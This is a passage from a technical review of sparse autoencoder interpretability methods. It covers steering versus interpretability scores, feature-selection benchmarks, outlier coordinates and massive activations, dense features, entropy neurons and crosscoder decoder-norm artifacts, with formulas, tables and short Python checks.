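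The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau_b$) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. Without ties, $\tau_b$ is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores order the same way minus the share they order oppositely, so the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. Both scores are for whole SAEs, so the correlation doesn't measure whether the most interpretable features *within* an SAE steer best.

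The average combines very different correlations. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and −0.22 among those with about 520, though the negative value is small enough to be chance. By model, the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B. Interpretability was a useful guide in some settings, especially with very sparse SAEs.

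To choose better features, Wang and colleagues propose measuring how much a feature changes the model's confidence. For the $k$ most probable next tokens, they compute the average negative log-probability,

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top } k}\ln p_j$$

then amplify one feature and compute it again. Features with the largest absolute change are candidates for steering. Their description of the measure seems to have the sign the wrong way round. They treat a low $C_k$ as high confidence, but with $k=2$, probabilities of 50% and 50% give 0.69, while 98% and 1% give 2.3. This doesn't affect the selection, which ignores the sign.

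The method improved steering in all three models:

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in their table give gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. The larger number may come from averaging the percentage gains of individual SAEs. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which makes the results look better than if they had chosen the group in advance.

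Both selection methods work by steering each candidate feature and examining the model's output. This takes one run per feature, or about 16,000 runs for each of these dictionaries, while the weight percentile requires none. Neither method uses the size of decoder weights, and the decoder vectors in this study all have length 1.

The paper also reports a correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering score from feature selection. This shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much selection helps. The paper makes a stronger claim, that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the best steering features, but the correlation doesn't use the steering scores after selection. Percentage gain is a different measure, because an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large gain.

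### Features that fire selectively but steer badly

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, provides evidence about individual features. Tan, He and colleagues gave ten agents 20 concepts each, such as Portuguese text or tax filings. For each concept, an agent had to find the best feature in a 131,072-feature SAE from layer 9 or 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent could write test texts and see which features fired, but it couldn't try steering before submitting its choice.

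The benchmark compares each choice with a reference feature picked by experts, using three scores:

- **Rank** shows how strongly the feature fires on texts about the concept, relative to the rest of the dictionary. The reference feature scores 100.
- **Selectivity** shows how well its activation separates those texts from similar ones without the concept. Perfect separation scores 100, and chance scores 0.
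- **Steering** shows how much more of the concept appears in the model's output when one steers with the feature. If $T$ is an AI judge's average rating from 0 to 4, the score is

$$100\times\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{T_{\text{feature}}-\max(T_{\text{unsteered}},\,T_{\text{random}})}{4}\Big)$$

where the random control adds an equally long vector in a random direction.

The best agent scored 92.9 for selectivity, close to the experts' 98.9, but the highest steering score among agents was 31.5, against the experts' 57.8. Stronger activation did not lead to better steering across agents. The features chosen by Claude Opus 5 had a higher average rank score than those chosen by GPT-5.6 Sol (75.4 against 51.7) but a slightly lower steering score (29.0 against 30.2).

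The gap between the agents and the experts is partly due to how the benchmark chose its reference features. Some came from public steering presets, so people already knew they steered well, while the agents had only activations to work from.

For Portuguese, the choices differed widely:

| Chosen by | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and Kimi K3 | 100 | 100 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 100 | 88.8 |
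| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1 | 41.7 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's feature is a counterexample to judging features by activation strength. By the benchmark's formula, its rank score of 4.0 means that its average position in the dictionary was about 49 times further down than that of the experts' feature. It still made the model write Portuguese at least as reliably. Its activation on Portuguese sentences was about 3.5 to 10, against 14 to 19 for the experts' feature, so it contributes much less in ordinary use. Tan and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each submitted feature, so the steering score measures the effect a feature can have rather than its usual effect.

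In this example, selectivity predicted steering better than strength did. The three features that separated Portuguese well from other text also steered well, and the one that fired more on an English control sentence than on Portuguese had no effect. This doesn't hold for every concept, since on average the agents' features were nearly as selective as the experts' but steered about half as well.

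### Labels that hold at one strength

A feature that passes a steering test at one strength can behave differently at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered features at many strengths, alone and in groups, and compared them with random directions. They used unit-length decoder vectors, so at a given strength, the vector they added had the same length for every feature steered alone.

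One feature in Qwen3-1.7B fires most strongly on passages where the model says that it is only an AI. Without steering, such disclaimers appeared in 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity. But when the feature was added at a strength of 500, about a third of the residual stream's average length, the model often switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at 1,000 the disclaimers disappeared. Subtracting a similarly labeled feature in Gemma-2-2B at a strength of 200 made that model speak as "we".

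Such switches may be rare. The researchers screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features and found no other switch that left the text coherent. Many of the altered texts had already degenerated. Standard repetition checks missed this, even where the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. A steering test that counts only the intended words could therefore score degenerated text as a success.

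They measured an average length of 772 for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Duan's push at layer 12 had a length of 1, probably less than 1% of the stream's length there. Rounding errors may account for part of such small changes, which could be one reason Duan's predictions were weakest for Gemma.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tested a group of three Qwen features that point in nearly perpendicular directions. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left the model's recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Subtracting all three at that strength replaced content with placeholders in 7 of 72 answers. The combined change was about twice as large, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the combination matters. But random changes that distorted the residual stream by the same amount produced placeholder text in only 6 of 2,400 answers. No ranking of single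 features, whether by decoder weight, activation or individual ablation effect, would have identified this group.

Activation did help to find influential features in this study. To choose features to steer, the researchers compared each feature's average activation on three sets of answers: introspective answers that used the model's characteristic vocabulary, such as philosophical terms in Qwen, introspective answers that didn't, and practical instructions. They ranked features by how much more each one fired on the first set than on the other two. In all three models tested, suppressing a feature near the top of this ranking cut the vocabulary to between 9% and 40% of its usual rate. The ranking did not use decoder weights, but it compared activation between texts that did and didn't show the behaviour, which is more specific than measuring how strongly a feature fires.

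## Features whose decoder weights mislead

Weight rank is misleading for several known kinds of feature. Some have a large top weight only because one coordinate of the residual stream has very large values. Others have small projected weights but change the output through the final normalisation. A few lines of code can flag most of these features.

### Coordinates that are always large

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that the residual stream of a trained transformer has special axes, although in theory it should have none apart from the exceptions described earlier. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales the updates for each coordinate separately. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, also attributes it to Adam, and notes that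 the coordinates differ widely in scale when they should be about equally large.

An SAE trained to minimise squared error has to prioritise the large coordinates. If one coordinate has a value of 1,000, a 1% error there adds as much to the loss as errors of 1 on a hundred other coordinates. Some features will therefore have a lot of their decoder weight on that coordinate, which gives them a high weight percentile whether or not they affect the output much.

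To find these features, check which axis each top weight falls on. `W` again holds the normalised decoder vectors of the live features:

```python
axis = np.abs(W).argmax(axis=1)
counts = np.bincount(axis, minlength=W.shape[1])
suspects = np.argsort(-counts)[:10]
```

If decoder vectors pointed in random directions, each of the 2,304 axes would have the top weights of about seven of the 16,384 features. An axis with 100 top weights is clearly unusual, and you can check whether it is an outlier from the mean and spread of the residual stream on that coordinate. You can then recompute the percentiles without the outlier coordinates. If a feature drops from the 98th percentile to the 40th, its high rank came from the outliers. Recomputing removes only this source of error, because the new percentile still depends on the choice of axes.

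### Massive activations

Massive activations are huge values in a few coordinates, often on only a few tokens, such as the first. Early feedforward layers write them, which creates attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of the text. Leaving out the first token, as the ablation protocol does, helps in some models. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance along the largest principal component (PC1), the direction in which the residual stream varies most. They found that leaving out the first token reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but that it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

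An SAE can rebuild this component with a single feature that points along it. But it can also use two features that mostly point elsewhere, as long as the unwanted parts cancel. If $v$ is the direction of PC1 and $u$ is any perpendicular direction, two such decoder vectors are

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

Suppose the component has size 10 and $\cos\theta = 0.2$. Both features then fire at 25. Each writes 5 along $v$ (PC1), and their contributions of +24.5 and −24.5 along $u$ cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect. Ablating one feature removes 5 along $v$ and leaves an error of 24.5 along $u$, where the original had nothing. The ablation effect is large even though $u$ is arbitrary and another training run would probably produce a different one.

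Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models and found 38 to 106 tiles in each, about 1% of live features. To test whether broken cancellation causes the damage, they removed only the part of each important feature's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1. In four models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole contribution, although it left the reconstruction of PC1 intact.

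The table shows how many features have a match in a second training run, meaning a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The columns for the top 50 differ in how those 50 were selected.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | All live features | Top 50 by ablation | Top 50 by gradient × activation | Top 50 by ablation, PC1-aligned features excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
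| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 17.0% | 90.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 45.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects don't reappear, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Ranking by gradient score doesn't avoid this problem, and in Gemma-2-9B it selects mostly unstable features where ablation selects stable ones. The gradient score is the attribution from the earlier protocol, with absolute values summed over tokens.

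Part of the problem comes from setting activations to zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced a feature's non-zero activations with other non-zero values from the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 had a match. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% did.

Delisle and Tan didn't measure top weights, but tiles could easily rank high. If PC1 lay entirely on one axis, a feature with a squared cosine similarity of 0.01 to PC1 would have an entry of 0.1 on that axis. For a vector with 2,304 entries, this is above the 99th percentile of the random baseline. The heuristic could then label a tile a driver, and an ablation test would seem to confirm the label. If PC1 were instead spread evenly over four axes, the feature's entries on those axes would be only 0.05 each and wouldn't stand out.

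The simplest remedy is to exclude every feature whose squared cosine similarity to PC1 is at least 0.01. With `X` as a sample of residual stream vectors, the code is:

```python
C = X - X.mean(axis=0)
variances, directions = np.linalg.eigh(C.T @ C)
pc1_share = variances[-1] / variances.sum()
alignment = (W @ directions[:, -1])**2
keep = alignment < 0.01
```

This cut-off excluded 0.7–3.9% of live features. The average ablation effect of GPT-2's top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats per prediction, so most of the original list's apparent importance came from features aligned with PC1. In narrow models, the cut-off also excludes some ordinary features. About 2.4% of random directions would exceed it in Pythia-70M, which has 512 coordinates, and about 0.6% in GPT-2, which has 768.

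If you can train a new SAE, you can bypass PC1 by subtracting it from the activations before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the models where important features had been less reproducible than average, this raised the share of matched top-50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the reconstruction error outside PC1 by 0.8–33.9% across the models tested.

Delisle and Tan also tested whether the corrected rankings give better features for switching a model's choice between "is" and "are". Success meant changing the answer when the subject changed but not when another noun did. With features from the original rankings, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The corrected rankings, which exclude PC1-aligned features, raised it to only 9%, 32% and 4%.

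PC1 also inflates variance explained, the usual measure of an SAE's quality. If PC1 holds 97% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, the SAE can miss 20% of the remaining variance and still explain 99.4% of the total. Delisle and Tan's Qwen SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the error outside PC1 was typically only 2–5% larger than the total error.

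### Large averages that stop features from firing

Outlier coordinates can also prevent features from ever firing. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied coordinates that have nearly the same large value on every token. Write $\mu$ for the average activity and $w_i$ for feature $i$'s encoder weights. Before training, when all offsets are zero, the feature's raw encoder output is

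$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the rest vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An encoder weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate adds about 10 to the raw output, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10. Either shift is so large that the rest of the input hardly matters, so the feature fires on every token with the positive weight and never fires with the negative one.

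Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the expected share of features that ReLU keeps at zero on all of 100,000 tokens is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

A TopK SAE loses more features, because a feature also has to be among the $K$ largest on at least one token. For an SAE with 8,192 features and $K = 64$, the formulas give these shares at the start of training:

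| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the measured share of features that never rose above zero, and 0.89 with the share that never reached the top $K$. The formulas assume normally distributed activity and overestimate some death rates, because occasional extreme inputs activate features that they count as dead.

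Training can revive dead features, but slowly. Features that lose out to others start firing when those others shrink, and features with negative raw outputs start firing only after the SAE's bias learns the average. In simulations with $\gamma$ of at least 30, 75–90% of features were still dead after 2 million training steps.

This may affect a feature's weight percentile by changing the features it is compared with. Some SAEs, including those of Delisle and Tan, start with encoder weights equal to the decoder vectors. There, the features that survive a large average are the ones that point along it, so their decoder vectors have larger entries than usual on the outlier coordinates. If training preserves some of this pattern, a feature without such entries will have a low percentile, even if its top weight would be typical elsewhere. Simon and colleagues didn't measure top weights, so this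 is a guess.

The warning signs are a high $\gamma$ and a large share of dead features. Simon and colleagues apply LayerNorm to each token before computing $\gamma$, so that differences in scale between tokens don't hide the outliers. When training a new SAE, you can reduce the number of dead features by setting the initial bias to the centre of the activations. This cut the share of features dead at the start from 83% to near zero for the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3. It failed for the genomic model Evo1, where 73% remained dead because four of 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance. Rescaling all components to equal variance fixed this. If the SAE is already trained, you can only exclude the dead features, as the percentile procedure does.

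This is less of a concern for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every one they tested. But a low $\gamma$ doesn't rule out tiles. Delisle and Tan found that GPT-2, which has a $\gamma$ below 1, was among the most affected models, even though they subtracted the average before training. Centring removes a constant offset, but it doesn't remove massive activations, because they occur on only some tokens.

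### Dense features

Most SAE features fire rarely, but some fire on more than 10% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied these dense features (also called latents) in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), mainly using the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They removed the subspace spanned by one layer's dense features and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features, but removing an equally large set of ordinary features didn't have this effect. Dense features therefore seem to reflect something in the model and not just a flaw in SAE training.

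Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder vectors. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The ranking uses each feature's largest absolute decoder weight, so two exactly opposite vectors always get the same weight percentile, and the ranking counts one direction twice.

To find the pairs, Sun and colleagues compute

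$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

where $e_i$ is feature $i$'s encoder vector. If both similarities are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Two near-identical features would also score high, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. Most features that fire on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pair is better treated as one feature with a signed activation, $f_i - f_j$.

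Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features into six classes:

| Class | What it tracks | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in either direction |
| Context binding | The current subject, which differs between texts | Long runs of activation, mostly in middle layers |
| Nullspace | How uncertain the model's prediction is, in some cases | Over 20% of the encoder vector's length in directions the output matrix barely reads |
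| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Part of speech predicts when it fires |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity with PC1 above 0.75 |

They didn't compute the features' top weights, but the mechanisms suggest what a weight rank would reflect in each class.

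**Principal-component features** are the most likely to rank high, because PC1 often lies along a few outlier coordinates. When it does, their rank reflects the size of those coordinates. Unlike tiles, these features lie close to PC1 and tend to reappear across runs. Delisle and Tan found two of them in their Gemma-2-2B SAEs.

**Position and meaningful-word features** could rank anywhere, depending on how their directions align with the axes. Position features track how far into a sentence the model is, which is relevant to whether a full stop comes next. Later layers can use this information, so neither the top weight nor the list of promoted tokens would show the features' full effect.

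**Context-binding features** have no single fixed effect to rank. In one text, a pair of them seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered with such pairs and asked a language model which of the two subjects the resulting text was closer to. For the 11 best pairs, 2–5% of the answers were "unclear" when the examples of the subjects came from the same text, compared with 53–80% when they came from other texts. The direction may represent whatever subject is current, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to describe.

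**Alphabet features** have a direct effect, but it is distributed across hundreds of tokens. The spread of their projected weights measures that effect better than their largest weight does. Layer 25, the last layer, has 114 alphabet features, 21 of which are dense.

**Nullspace features** can have any top weight while their projected weights are close to zero. They act through the final normalisation.

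Dense features fire so often that many will pass a cut-off based on average activation. The heuristic would class them as drivers or leave them unnamed, depending on a top weight that may mean little. It is safer to put features that fire on over 10% of tokens in a separate list. When ablating them, it is also safer to replace their activation with its average instead of zero, which keeps the constant part of their contribution. Sun and colleagues' classes cover less than half of the dense features, so many will remain unexplained.

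### Features that act through the final normalisation

Neurons in the model's own MLP layers provide some of the clearest evidence that components with small projected weights can affect the output. A neuron's output weights play the same role as a feature's decoder vector. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied *entropy neurons* in the last MLP layer, which have unusually large output weights but barely change the logits directly. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, so the size of these weights suggests that the model uses the neurons.

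They work by making the residual stream longer. Suppose it has a length of 100 and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 75, in a direction that the output matrix ignores. The new length is $\sqrt{100^2 + 75^2} = 125$. The final normalisation divides by this length, so all the logits shrink to 80% of their previous size. If "Paris" led "London" by 2 logits, it now leads by 1.6, and its odds over "London" fall from 7.4:1 to 5.0:1. The tokens stay in the same order, but the model is less confident.

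The projected weight does not capture this because it treats the normalisation factor $r$ as fixed. To separate the two effects, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, first normally and then with $r$ held at its original value. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, fixing $r$ removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all.

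This is possible because the output matrix barely responds to some directions. In GPT-2 Small, the last dozen or so of the matrix's 768 singular values, which measure how strongly it responds to different directions, are almost zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into this near-null space. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in several other models, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In repeated text, where a model's next-token predictions tend to become very confident, entropy neurons reduce that confidence, which limits the loss when the repetition ends.

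Later work found the same mechanism in SAE features. In the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, Sun and colleagues found that only 0.4% of features had more than 20% of their encoder vector's length in the output matrix's ten weakest directions, but these nullspace features made up 40% of the layer's dense features. Removing activity along the decoder vector of one of them, feature 14325, changed the uncertainty of the predictions far more than doing the same for random features. Holding the normalisation factor constant greatly reduced this change. Other nullspace features had little effect, so writing to these directions isn't enough to make a feature influential.

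To find candidates, measure how much of each decoder vector lies in the $k$ weakest directions. `O` is the centred output matrix from the earlier code:

```python
strength, directions = np.linalg.eigh(O.T @ O)
weakest = directions[:, :k]
null_fraction = np.linalg.norm(W @ weakest, axis=1)
```

A random vector with $D$ entries has a null fraction of about $\sqrt{k/D}$, which is 0.066 for $k = 10$ and $D = 2{,}304$. Candidates well above this level need two ablations, one with the normalisation factor free to change and one with it fixed. If the first has a much larger effect, the feature acts mainly through normalisation. The test is cleanest in the last layer, because a vector written earlier can also pass through later layers.

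This error is the opposite of the one with interference weights, where a large projected weight hardly affects the output. Stolfo and colleagues also describe *token frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. The tokens these neurons promote most may look like an arbitrary list of common or rare words, because the effect is a pattern across the whole vocabulary.

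### Model-specific features that aren't specific

Crosscoders are SAEs that learn one dictionary for two models, and researchers use their decoder weights to sort features into classes. The two models are often a base model and a version trained for chat. Each feature has one activation $f_j$, shared by both models, but two decoder vectors, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If a feature's base vector has a length of zero, the natural reading is that chat training introduced it. The *relative decoder norm* turns this into a score:

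$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) class features as base-only when $\Delta_j$ is from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 to 1. This is a better use of decoder weights than ranking a dictionary by raw norm, because rescaling a feature changes both of its decoder vectors by the same factor and leaves $\Delta_j$ the same.

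Minder and colleagues nevertheless found that most of the chat-only features in a standard crosscoder weren't specific to the chat model. They traced the errors to the L1 penalty:

$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

The penalty can go wrong in two ways. The first is *complete shrinkage*, where it reduces a model's vector to zero even though the concept is present in that model. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and its feature always fires at 1. If the base vector has length $b$, it contributes $(0.3 - b)^2 + \lambda b$ to the loss. With $\lambda = 0.6$, this is smallest at $b = 0$. The same penalty shortens the chat vector from 1 to 0.7. The feature then scores exactly 1, which places it in the chat-only range. The concept's true strengths would give a score of 0.85, outside that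 range.

The second is *latent decoupling*, in which other features reconstruct the concept in the base model. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same unit vector. One shared feature firing at 1 adds a penalty of $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that both fire at 1 add the same total penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in a trained crosscoder, with both features pointing in exactly the same direction.

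To detect both problems, they use a test called *latent scaling*. It asks what multiple of the feature's chat contribution best fits the base model's activity $h^{\text{base}}$. The least-squares answer is

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\; d_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x)}{\sum_x f_j(x)^2\,\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}$$

Dividing this by the same quantity for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a chat-specific feature and near 1 for a feature equally present in both models.

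Computing the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error shows which problem occurred. After complete shrinkage, the missing concept is in the base model's error. In the example, both models' errors contain 0.3 of the concept, so the error ratio is 1. After latent decoupling, other features put the concept in the base model's reconstruction. Minder and colleagues count a feature as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

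They trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, both with about 100 active features per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed the test. The histogram of its scores still had three clean peaks, for base-only, shared and chat-only features, so one could not detect the failures from the histogram's shape.

The second crosscoder used BatchTopK, which doesn't penalise the length of decoder vectors and so doesn't push the base vector towards zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because splitting a shared concept into two features uses two of the limited places for active features instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test, and its relative decoder norms correlated with the two ratios at 0.73 and 0.87.

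Minder and colleagues then checked which features account for the chat model's behaviour. They added features' chat contributions to the base model's activity, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms and split them in half by norm. On nine tokens near the start of the answer, the higher half reduced the divergence by 50% and the lower half by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower half. When they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the higher half did almost as well as the best BatchTopK features.

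If you have only an L1 crosscoder, you can use latent scaling to correct many of the errors from decoder norms. But it doesn't show whether a chat-specific feature represents a new concept or an old one that now fires on different texts. The main experiments also cover only middle layers of small models.

Researchers still use the relative decoder norm. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies it to a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Such comparisons need the two models' activations on a common scale. If one model's activations were twice as long as the other's, a fully shared feature could score 0.75. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which standard crosscoders favour shared features over exclusive ones because the training loss rewards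 features that help reconstruct both models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also notes that training doesn't enforce exclusivity, so researchers must judge it afterwards from the decoder norms.

Replacing L1 with BatchTopK can also bring back the problem with massive activations. An L1 penalty discourages tiles because it penalizes total activation, which is 50 for the two tiles in the earlier example but would be only 10 for a single feature along PC1. Across eight models, Delisle and Tan found that 95–100% of the 50 most important features reappeared in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. With BatchTopK, only 17.5% did in GPT-2 and 14% in Pythia-1.4B, though 72.5% did in Gemma-2-2B, the model that Minder and colleagues used.

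Crosscoders can have the same problem. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on Pythia-1.4B, and only 3–4% of the top 50 features reappeared between runs. Bypassing PC1 in both inputs raised this to 83–93%. Combining BatchTopK with a PC1 bypass therefore makes sense for a pair of models with massive activations.
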